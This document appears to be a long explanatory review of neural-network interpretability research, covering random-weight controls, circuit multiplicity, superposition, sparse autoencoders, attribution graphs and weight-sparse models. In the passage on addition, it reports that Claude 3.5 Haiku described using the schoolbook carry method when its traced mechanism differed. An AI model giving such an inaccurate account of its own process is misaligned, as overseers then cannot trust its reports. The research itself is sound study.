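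Adebayo and colleagues ran an early check of this kind in 2018 using the random networks described in the first section. Leavitt and Morcos report that Adebayo's team also compared the explanations with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using the network. The two were often very similar. People find edges meaningful, which is partly why the explanations looked convincing.

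*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the check into a statistical test. It trains probes to predict from the activations of BERT, a language model, whether a sentence from a film review is positive. It then repeats this with 100 copies of BERT that have random weights. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (100 + 1)

If four random networks do at least as well as the trained one, *p* is 5/101, or just under 0.05. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained network, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When the probes instead identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from the random networks.

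These probes correctly detected information in the activations. But much of it was already in the words, and random layers had merely passed it on, so the probes' success doesn't show that the network had learned to compute it.

The control can also support a claim. In another experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from a small language model's activations. Probes on the model's embeddings of the place names accounted for about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% after random layers, but the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. So the trained layers had added some information about location or made it easier to read.

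Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoders, comparing language models with up to 6.9 billion weights to versions with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each feature, and they measured how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. The explanations often scored similarly for trained and random models, especially the larger ones.

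An explanation such as "active on the word *the*" may be true of a random network, because even random layers respond differently to different words. The score measures whether the explanation fits the activations, so it can't show whether training created the feature. But using another measure, Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they usually remained specific to one or a few.

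Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model and made parts of the autoencoder random. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary ones. But in one version, the directions could still move during training, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. That leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, so a good score for this version doesn't prove that learning is unnecessary.

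The same kind of control can test a language model that reads weights as text. If someone shuffles a network's weights, the language model's description of that network should change.

Defenders of these methods can reply that some failures are specific to certain methods or models. Heap and colleagues themselves cite two studies, one of very small language models and one of chess-playing models, in which sparse autoencoders clearly distinguished trained from random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers the reply that better methods will solve the problem, and answers that many improvements so far have consisted of adding controls like these. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses.

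Fitting a trained network better than a random one is still only weak evidence that an explanation is correct. It shows that the fit depends on training, but the fit of a false explanation can depend on training too.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

Testing an explanation on some inputs cannot show whether it holds on others. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an explanation by how short a proof of the model's accuracy it allows.

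Suppose a network receives two whole numbers from 1 to 100 and should output the larger one. We can prove how accurate it is without understanding how it works by running it on all 10,000 pairs. But if we have found that it gives each number a score and outputs the number with the higher score, we only need to check that each number from 2 to 100 has a higher score than the number before it. These 99 comparisons prove that the network is right about all 10,000 pairs.

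Real networks also do things that the explanation leaves out. Suppose neighbouring numbers have scores at least 0.2 apart, and we can show that the unexplained parts of the network never shift a comparison by more than 0.3. Numbers two or more apart have scores at least 0.4 apart, so the network must compare them correctly. But it might get neighbours wrong, and they make up 198 of the pairs. The short proof therefore guarantees only 98.02% accuracy, even if the network never makes a mistake.

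A good explanation makes the proof short while keeping the guaranteed accuracy close to the true accuracy. The proof has to check every claim it relies on, so a false explanation can't shorten it in this way. If the scores were not in order, for example, some of the 99 comparisons would fail, however plausible the explanation sounded.

Even a nearly complete explanation can get a weak guarantee from this method. The proof has to allow for the worst case in everything left unexplained, and in a network with many layers these allowances can add up until the guarantee is useless. The method also requires an exact definition of the correct output, which is easy to write for picking the larger of two numbers but not for a chatbot's reply.

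## Can several explanations fit the same model equally well?

Two conflicting explanations of a model can pass the same tests. This may not be a problem when two sets of weights compute the same function, two models fit the same data, or two networks use different algorithms for the same task. It is more serious when both explanations are of a single network.

### Different weights, same function

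Suppose a network has a layer of 8 units. If we swap two of them, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the output stays the same, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. There are 8! = 40,320 possible orders.

Some networks use tanh as their non-linear function. It turns any total into a number between −1 and 1, and tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*). If we reverse the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias, its activation also changes sign, and reversing the signs of its outgoing weights cancels this out. We can do this to any of the 8 units, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. Since the units can also be ordered in 8! ways, 8! × 2⁸ = 10,321,920 settings of the layer compute the same function.

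If a unit replaces negative totals with zero, its weights and bias can also be rescaled without changing what it contributes to the next layer. The unit from the first section, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −3, outputs 4 for the inputs 4 and 1. If its outgoing weight is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the next layer. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by 10 gives 20, −10 and −30, and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives 0.05. The unit still contributes 2. Any positive factor works, so infinitely many settings are equivalent.

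Changes like these are called symmetries. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers reordered the units of independently trained networks to match each other and could then merge the networks. So part of the difference between two training runs may be only the order of the units.

This supports the charge that explaining a single weight's value is guesswork, because the function doesn't determine whether the weight is 2 or 20, or whether it belongs to the third unit or the seventh. But the ratio between the unit's two incoming weights is −2 in every version, so it isn't arbitrary to say that the first input counts twice as much as the second, and in the opposite direction.

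### From outputs back to weights

Sussmann (1992), in *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map*, proved that for a network with one layer of tanh units and no redundant ones, the only changes that preserve the function are reordering the units and flipping their signs. The network's outputs for all possible inputs therefore determine its weights, except for these changes.

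In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), Rolnick and Kording showed how to find the weights of many networks whose units replace negative totals with zero. Each unit creates a kink in the output where it switches on. For the unit above, the kink is where the first input is 2 if the second input is 1, and where the first input is 3 if the second is 3. The line through these two points is 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 3, which gives the unit's weights and bias up to a common factor. In deeper networks, the kinks of later layers bend where they meet those of earlier layers, which reveals the layer a unit belongs to.

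In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the weights of a network with one layer of 512 units, trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained larger networks to imitate its outputs and then merged units that had learned the same thing.

Imitations made with only the original training images matched the outputs closely, but the recovered weights were wrong. The average cosine distance between the true and recovered weights of a unit was 0.72, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. Adding two noisy copies of each image, one with random amounts added to the pixels and one with random amounts subtracted, reduced the average distance to 0.00000003.

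Noise that raised some pixels and lowered others didn't help, probably because the changes mostly cancelled out in each unit's total. So matching a network's outputs on familiar inputs may reveal little about its weights, but better-chosen inputs can reveal them almost exactly.

### Different models, same data

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. There are 142,506 ways to choose five inputs out of 30 for a regression, and Breiman noted that many of these models generally have an error within 1% of the lowest.

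We can sometimes list all the good models. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented an algorithm that finds every small tree whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. With this list, we can check whether an input is important in all the good trees or only in some.

Models that do equally well on ordinary test data may behave differently in new conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification and found it in networks that differed only in their random seeds. The two delivery models that used both map and odometer distances have the same problem. They make similar predictions for ordinary trips, but for a trip that is 3 km on the map and 4 km on the odometer because of a detour, the first predicts 22.9 minutes and the second predicts 17.1, because its odometer coefficient is negative.

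Each model's coefficients still describe exactly how it computes its predictions, but using either set to explain why deliveries take as long as they do would be a guess.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Networks trained on the same task may also use different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Some networks placed the two numbers on a circle and added their angles, which is the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had recovered. Others took the midpoint between the two positions on the circle. Zhong and colleagues call the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza.

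It works because the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. A network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. These are the midpoints for four pairs whose sum is 1 modulo 7, with the score each algorithm gives the correct answer:

| Pair | Midpoint | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) | 1 | 1 |
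| 0 and 1 | (0.81, 0.39) | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | (−0.56, −0.27) | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | (0.20, 0.10) | 1 | 0.22 |

The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, where *a* and *b* are the two numbers and *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle. When the numbers are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines meet, so the answer is hard to identify.

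The two algorithms therefore make different predictions, which Zhong and colleagues tested on two networks. In the first, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the inputs. When they kept only one of this network's circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for 75%. Its accuracy fell to 33%, and it got every sum wrong at certain input differences. With three circles, each weak at different input differences, its accuracy was 91%. The second network's scores did not depend on the difference in this way, and it got every sum right with three circles.

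The Pizza network had no adjustable attention, which the Clock uses to multiply. The Pizza only needs absolute values, which ordinary units can compute easily. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza in parallel.

Both networks had circles in their embeddings, so a researcher who examined only the embeddings could have concluded that both used the Clock. That conclusion would have been plausible but wrong about the Pizza network, and measurements were enough to refute it.

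*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its circle, and combining a few frequencies singles out the correct one.

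This theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The paper confirmed this for Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention.

I think the two accounts are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. We can use the shared algorithm to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will use, but we have to know whether the network is a Clock or a Pizza to predict which sums will be difficult for it.

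### A dispute over shuffles

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Suppose a network receives two of these shuffles and must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. This is an example of group multiplication, and researchers have disagreed about how networks do it.

We can write a shuffle of cards as a matrix. If the shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 3, the matrix has a 1 in row 3, column 1. Multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix for doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks encode shuffles as matrices in a similar way and effectively multiply them. They supported this by analyzing the weights and outputs and by running ablations.

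In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained under the same conditions and reached a different conclusion. They found units that sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as the 24 shuffles that move the card in position 1 to position 3. A network can combine these sets without multiplying whole matrices. If the first shuffle moves a card from position 1 to 4 and the second moves it from 4 to 3, together they move it from 1 to 3. A few facts like this are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

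A shuffle belongs to that set of 24 exactly when its matrix has a 1 in row 3, column 1. Finding matrix entries in the weights therefore can't show whether the network multiplies matrices or uses cosets.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues identified structure that neither earlier team had described in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). They tested their more complete explanation by turning it into a proof of accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had proposed. Their explanation gave useful guarantees for many of their networks, while the two earlier explanations alone gave none.

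This dispute supports the charge of guesswork better than the Clock and the Pizza do, because a careful explanation backed by several kinds of evidence turned out to be incomplete and possibly wrong. But researchers could still test the explanations against each other without relying on which one seemed more convincing.

### Thousands of readings of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues used networks small enough that they could check a huge number of possible explanations. One network had two layers of three units and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

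Researchers ran every possible part of a network on its own and found 85 circuits that always gave the correct answer. They then tried to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of over 45,000.

One unit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each either 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we treat activations above 0.5 as "true", the unit is an OR gate. If we treat only those above 1.5 as "true", it is an AND gate.

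Méloux and colleagues also first chose two algorithms for XOR, then looked for them in the network. They found that 159 ways of matching the algorithms' steps to parts of the network passed every swap test, including at least one for each algorithm.

As layer size grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations.

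Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the same for its two-unit network, where A alone and B alone are symmetric, so no measure of simplicity can separate them. But swapping activations ruled out both explanations, so the problem is partly that the test for circuits was too weak.

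Another response is that we may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If an explanation is only meant to help people predict or control a network, several may be equally good.

I also don't think all 45,000 interpretations are serious rivals. Someone who calls the adding unit an AND gate and someone who calls it an OR gate agree about its activations, and each label leaves out a distinction that the activations contain. Saying that the unit adds its inputs removes the conflict. The two algorithms that passed every swap test are a bigger problem, because anyone who had tried only one would have thought the test confirmed it.

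### Many circuits in a language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternative ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for GPT-2 on a popular test task, where the model should continue a sentence like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna".

They first found a circuit that did the task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about as many as expected by chance. Each was 100% accurate with all other connections set to zero. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and they could still find other good circuits after excluding any one of the three. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many.

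I'm cautious about this conclusion because removing the first circuit from the model left 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, but accuracy was only 46%. Either the 96 shared connections matter a lot, or the second circuit works differently when other parts of the model are active. The intact model may not use a circuit even if that circuit can do the task in isolation.

Different circuits may also be different samples of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.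 Swapping activations between common and rare words also worked.

This result would mean little if the tests could never detect two mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained six small models that used different components for two different rules. The tests detected the difference. The researchers didn't examine individual features within a component, so differences at that level remain possible.

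Not all circuits are interchangeable, though. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make in circuit analysis, and the resulting circuits could not replace one another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found alternative circuits more often when a model was unsure of its answer than when it was confident. It also found that ablating units by setting them to zero led to completely different conclusions from replacing the same units' activations with those from other inputs.

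It is therefore fair to call an explanation guesswork when somebody finds one circuit and calls it *the* circuit for a task, but this criticism is weaker when researchers have looked for alternative circuits and checked what the circuits have in common.

### Explanations that fit any network

Swapping the activation of a single unit works best if each unit represents one thing. Units often don't, so researchers may first transform the activations into new variables, then swap one of those and transform everything back. They usually train the transformation to make the swaps succeed, but restrict it to linear transformations, such as rotations.

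Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the same task. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A complicated enough transformation can then map each input's activations to ones that produce the desired output, much like a lookup table.

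In their experiments, which used the same kind of sentence as Chen and colleagues, such transformations passed 100% of the swap tests on language models with random weights. A random network has not learned this task, so the explanation described the transformation rather than the network. This is the clearest support for the charge of guesswork, because any algorithm the researchers proposed would have passed the test.

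The transformations did much worse on sentences with names that were not in their training data, so testing on new names can expose them. Linear transformations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that represents such a variable non-linearly. Allowing only linear transformations might therefore exclude few correct explanations, although some smaller networks do have non-linear representations.

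But even linear transformations can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are" for singular and plural subjects. They imagine adding a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect the output.

Suppose this gender unit is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and a second unit is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. For "man", the activations sum to −3, and their difference (gender minus number) is −1. For "woman", the sum is 1. If we treat the sum and the difference as our new variables and give "man" the sum from "woman", we get a sum of 1 and a difference of −1. Transforming back gives a gender activation of 0 and a number activation of 1, so the model chooses "are". The swap itself makes the model appear to use gender to choose the verb.

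Sutter and colleagues found such misleading features in real language models for two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. We could expose the mistake in the imagined model by changing only the gender unit, because the verb would stay the same. In a real model, researchers first have to find the two directions that the transformation combined.

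## How much of a large language model can be explained?

To expose a misleading feature like the one that mixed gender with number, researchers need to know which directions in a model's activations represent which features. In small networks, they could often start from single units, such as the curve detectors. This rarely works in language models, because most of their units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

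### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has two units, but the network must keep track of whether a text is in French, whether it is a recipe and whether it contains computer code. It can give each feature its own direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

French: (1, 0)

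recipe: (−0.5, 0.87)

code: (−0.5, −0.87)

For a French text, the two activations are 1 and 0. A unit in the next layer can read a feature by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adding the products. This gives 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two features. Replacing negative totals with zero leaves 1 for French and 0 for the others, which are the correct values.

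For a French recipe, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87. The totals are 0.5 for French, 0.5 for recipe and −1 for code, so the network reads the right features at half their strength. If the French recipe also contains code, the three directions cancel and the network reads nothing. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same trade-off, in which the non-linear function suppresses rare, small interference but also shrinks the values that should remain.

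Neither unit has a meaning of its own here. The first is 1 for French and −0.5 for both recipes and code, and the second goes up for recipes and down for code.

A polysemantic unit doesn't prove superposition. If a two-unit network had only two features, with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the first unit would respond equally to both, even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own. We could separate these features by rotating the axes. With three features in two dimensions, no rotation gives each feature its own axis. The review therefore defines superposition by the directions of the features, not by what single units respond to.

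*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks and compared it to "simulating larger networks", but left open how much of this applies to real networks.

### Finding the directions

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to find such directions. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations of one layer. The autoencoder converts each set of activations into a much longer list of feature values, then uses the list to approximate the original activations. Its training penalises both errors in the approximation and having many features active at once.

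The ideal autoencoder for the layer with two units has three features. It calculates their values as described above, then multiplies each value by its feature's direction and adds up the results. The activations (1, 0) become the values 1, 0 and 0, which rebuild (1, 0) exactly. The values 2, 1 and 1 would also rebuild it, because the three directions add up to zero, but training favors the first set because it penalizes active features.

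The result is a list of unlabeled directions, called features. A person or another language model looks at the texts in which a feature is most active and writes a label such as "French". A convincing label is weak evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned, since Heap and colleagues found that labels scored similarly for trained models and models with random weights.

An autoencoder also doesn't explain how the next layer uses the features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that each feature typically combines very many units, each with its own non-linear function, so tracing one feature through a layer involves almost all of it. They explored an alternative called a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, using a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. The transcoder can then replace the original layer, and its units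 serve as the features.

### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a way to trace an answer through such features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a transcoder that covers all layers of units together. Each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and every later one.

Replacing the original units with these features gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original 50% of the time. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy predictions didn't inflate the figure.

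To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining errors back as fixed numbers and copy the original model's attention, which determines how information moves between words. The replacement model's output then matches the original's exactly, but they stress that the two models may still use different mechanisms.

An attribution graph shows how the active features influence each other and the answer. As with ordinary units, the strength of a connection is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight leading to the second.

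Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between nodes. The researchers remove the less important ones, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections may remain, so the researchers group related features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the sentence, or might first work out the state and then its capital.

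The graph contains the two-step route. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activate a group of features that promote naming a capital. This group and the "Texas" features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then tested this on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that weren't capitals. The model answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland.

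This last test is the best evidence for the two steps, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would give no reason to expect Sacramento. Some of the other results that agree with the graph are less informative. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their technique for changing features holds earlier layers fixed, which guarantees that certain effects on other features will match the graph. They therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output.

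The method can also show that a researcher's first guess was wrong. The team gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line, which ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, and suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a different line ending in "habit". The team had expected the model to improvise until it needed a rhyme. In a sample of 25 other poems, inserting a new planned word at this point made the next line end with that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

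### What a quarter of the prompts means

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure describes prompts they chose, not the whole model, and they say that even the successful examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The errors that the researchers add back in contain part of what is missing. The graph shows how much these errors contribute to an answer, but nobody can interpret them. The graph also shows what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. For instance, when Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in French, the "antonym" features seem to change where the model attends, an important step that the graph can't show.

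A transcoder may also oversimplify the mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an experiment with a small network whose mechanism was known. The network computed its output in several steps, but a cross-layer transcoder could produce the right outputs with direct connections from input to output, and the penalty on active features favoured this. The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" could be partly an artefact of this kind. The evidence for the "Texas" step is stronger, because exchanging it changed the original model's answer as expected.

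Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method, according to Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features. The graphs are therefore not just one company's interpretation of its own model, but replicating the method doesn't fill these gaps.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". Another group uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

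When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. They traced the 95 in that conversation and again found the features for the estimate and the last digit.

The model's account is partly right, since the model does use a memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do. But the account includes a carried 1 that isn't in the graph, and it leaves out the estimate. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its data, separately from learning to get sums right.

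The model's account was clear and human-sounding but mostly false. Analysing the activations gave a stranger explanation that makes testable predictions. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in other texts, including a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998, as the explanation implies.

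### Training with most weights at zero

Transcoders and autoencoders explain a model through a second network. Another approach is to train a language model whose own weights are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every part of the model and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit could have only a few connections.

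Researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

For example, quoted text in Python has to end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one unit is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The model still did the task when Gao and colleagues replaced the activations outside the circuit with their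 average values, but did badly when they removed the circuit.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list of numbers with one bracket or two. It averages the open brackets over the preceding text rather than counting them. If each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the circuit revealed a weakness that researchers might not have thought to look for.

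Gao and colleagues say that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping them readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. They chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because these looked simple. In a preliminary experiment, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary one, and changing the "type of quotation mark" in the sparse model made the ordinary one switch marks as well.

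### What one weight is for

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) came closest to asking the sceptic's question directly. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they took single weights from language models and tried to describe when each one matters.

The researchers first set a weight to zero and noted where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed rules describing these places, such as "near verbs of speech like *called* or *shouted*". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the model's error by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002. The rule has then recovered 80% of the effect. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and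 the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

These are the percentages of non-zero weights with a rule that passed:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new texts, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

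In Pythia-70m, 12% of the weights seem to have a simple purpose if the rules describing them are checked only on the text they came from. Almost all of these explanations failed the strict test. So explanations of single weights in an ordinary language model are close to guesswork.

This is not true of the sparse models, though most of their weights also had no adequate rule. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes or why training gave it that value.

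### Splitting the weights into parts

There may be better pieces of an ordinary model to study than single weights. Parameter decomposition splits each table of weights into a sum of simpler tables, each of which responds to one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output.

Take a layer that turns the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ into *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂. Its weights are [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. We could split them like this:

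[[1, 1], [1, −1]] = [[1, 1], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [1, −1]]

For the input (3, 3), the second part gives 0, so we can remove it without changing the output. For (3, −3), the first part gives 0, so we can remove that one instead. We could also split the table by columns, into [[1, 0], [1, 0]] and [[0, 1], [0, −1]], but then both inputs would need both parts. If the model mostly receives inputs like these two, the first split describes its computation better.

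The method looks for splits in which each input needs as few parts as possible and the unneeded parts can be removed in any combination. Without the second requirement, the method could treat two parts as unneeded when one adds 5 to an output and the other subtracts 5. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, but removing only one would change it by 5, showing that the model had been using them.

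*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a version that tests random combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches for the combinations that would damage the output most. This is a harder test, because random sampling can easily miss a few harmful combinations.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The model's 24 tables of weights yielded only about 10,000 parts, according to Goodfire, the company where most of the work took place. Many parts are active in recognisable contexts. In one attention layer, two parts together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Parts in attention layers typically span several attention heads, which may be one reason heads are so hard to study separately. The researchers also used their understanding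 of the parts to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions.

Unlike a transcoder, this method accounts for attention, and the parts it finds add up to the model's real weights. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim worry that a learned split of the weights may reflect the method's training objective instead of how the model computes. The hand edit is some evidence against this. The model is also tiny, so it isn't yet clear whether the method works on the models people use every day.

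### Explanations in sentences

Researchers have also trained language models to write plain-text descriptions of activations. Earlier methods needed training examples for which the researchers already knew what the activations contained. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids the need for such examples by using two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation vector (the list of activations at one point in a text) and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second tries to reconstruct the vector from those paragraphs alone. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction match the original closely.

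The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. A reconstruction can score well even if the text it is based on is false or unreadable. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train the copies on summaries of the passages that produced the activations, then discourage large changes in style.

The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, one might mention a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the general theme is usually right and that claims are more reliable when they recur over several neighbouring words. They also test descriptions by editing them. In the description for the "grab it" poem, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This steered the model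 to the new rhyme only about half the time.

An unreliable description can still help researchers find a real problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The team could check the data without relying on the descriptions.

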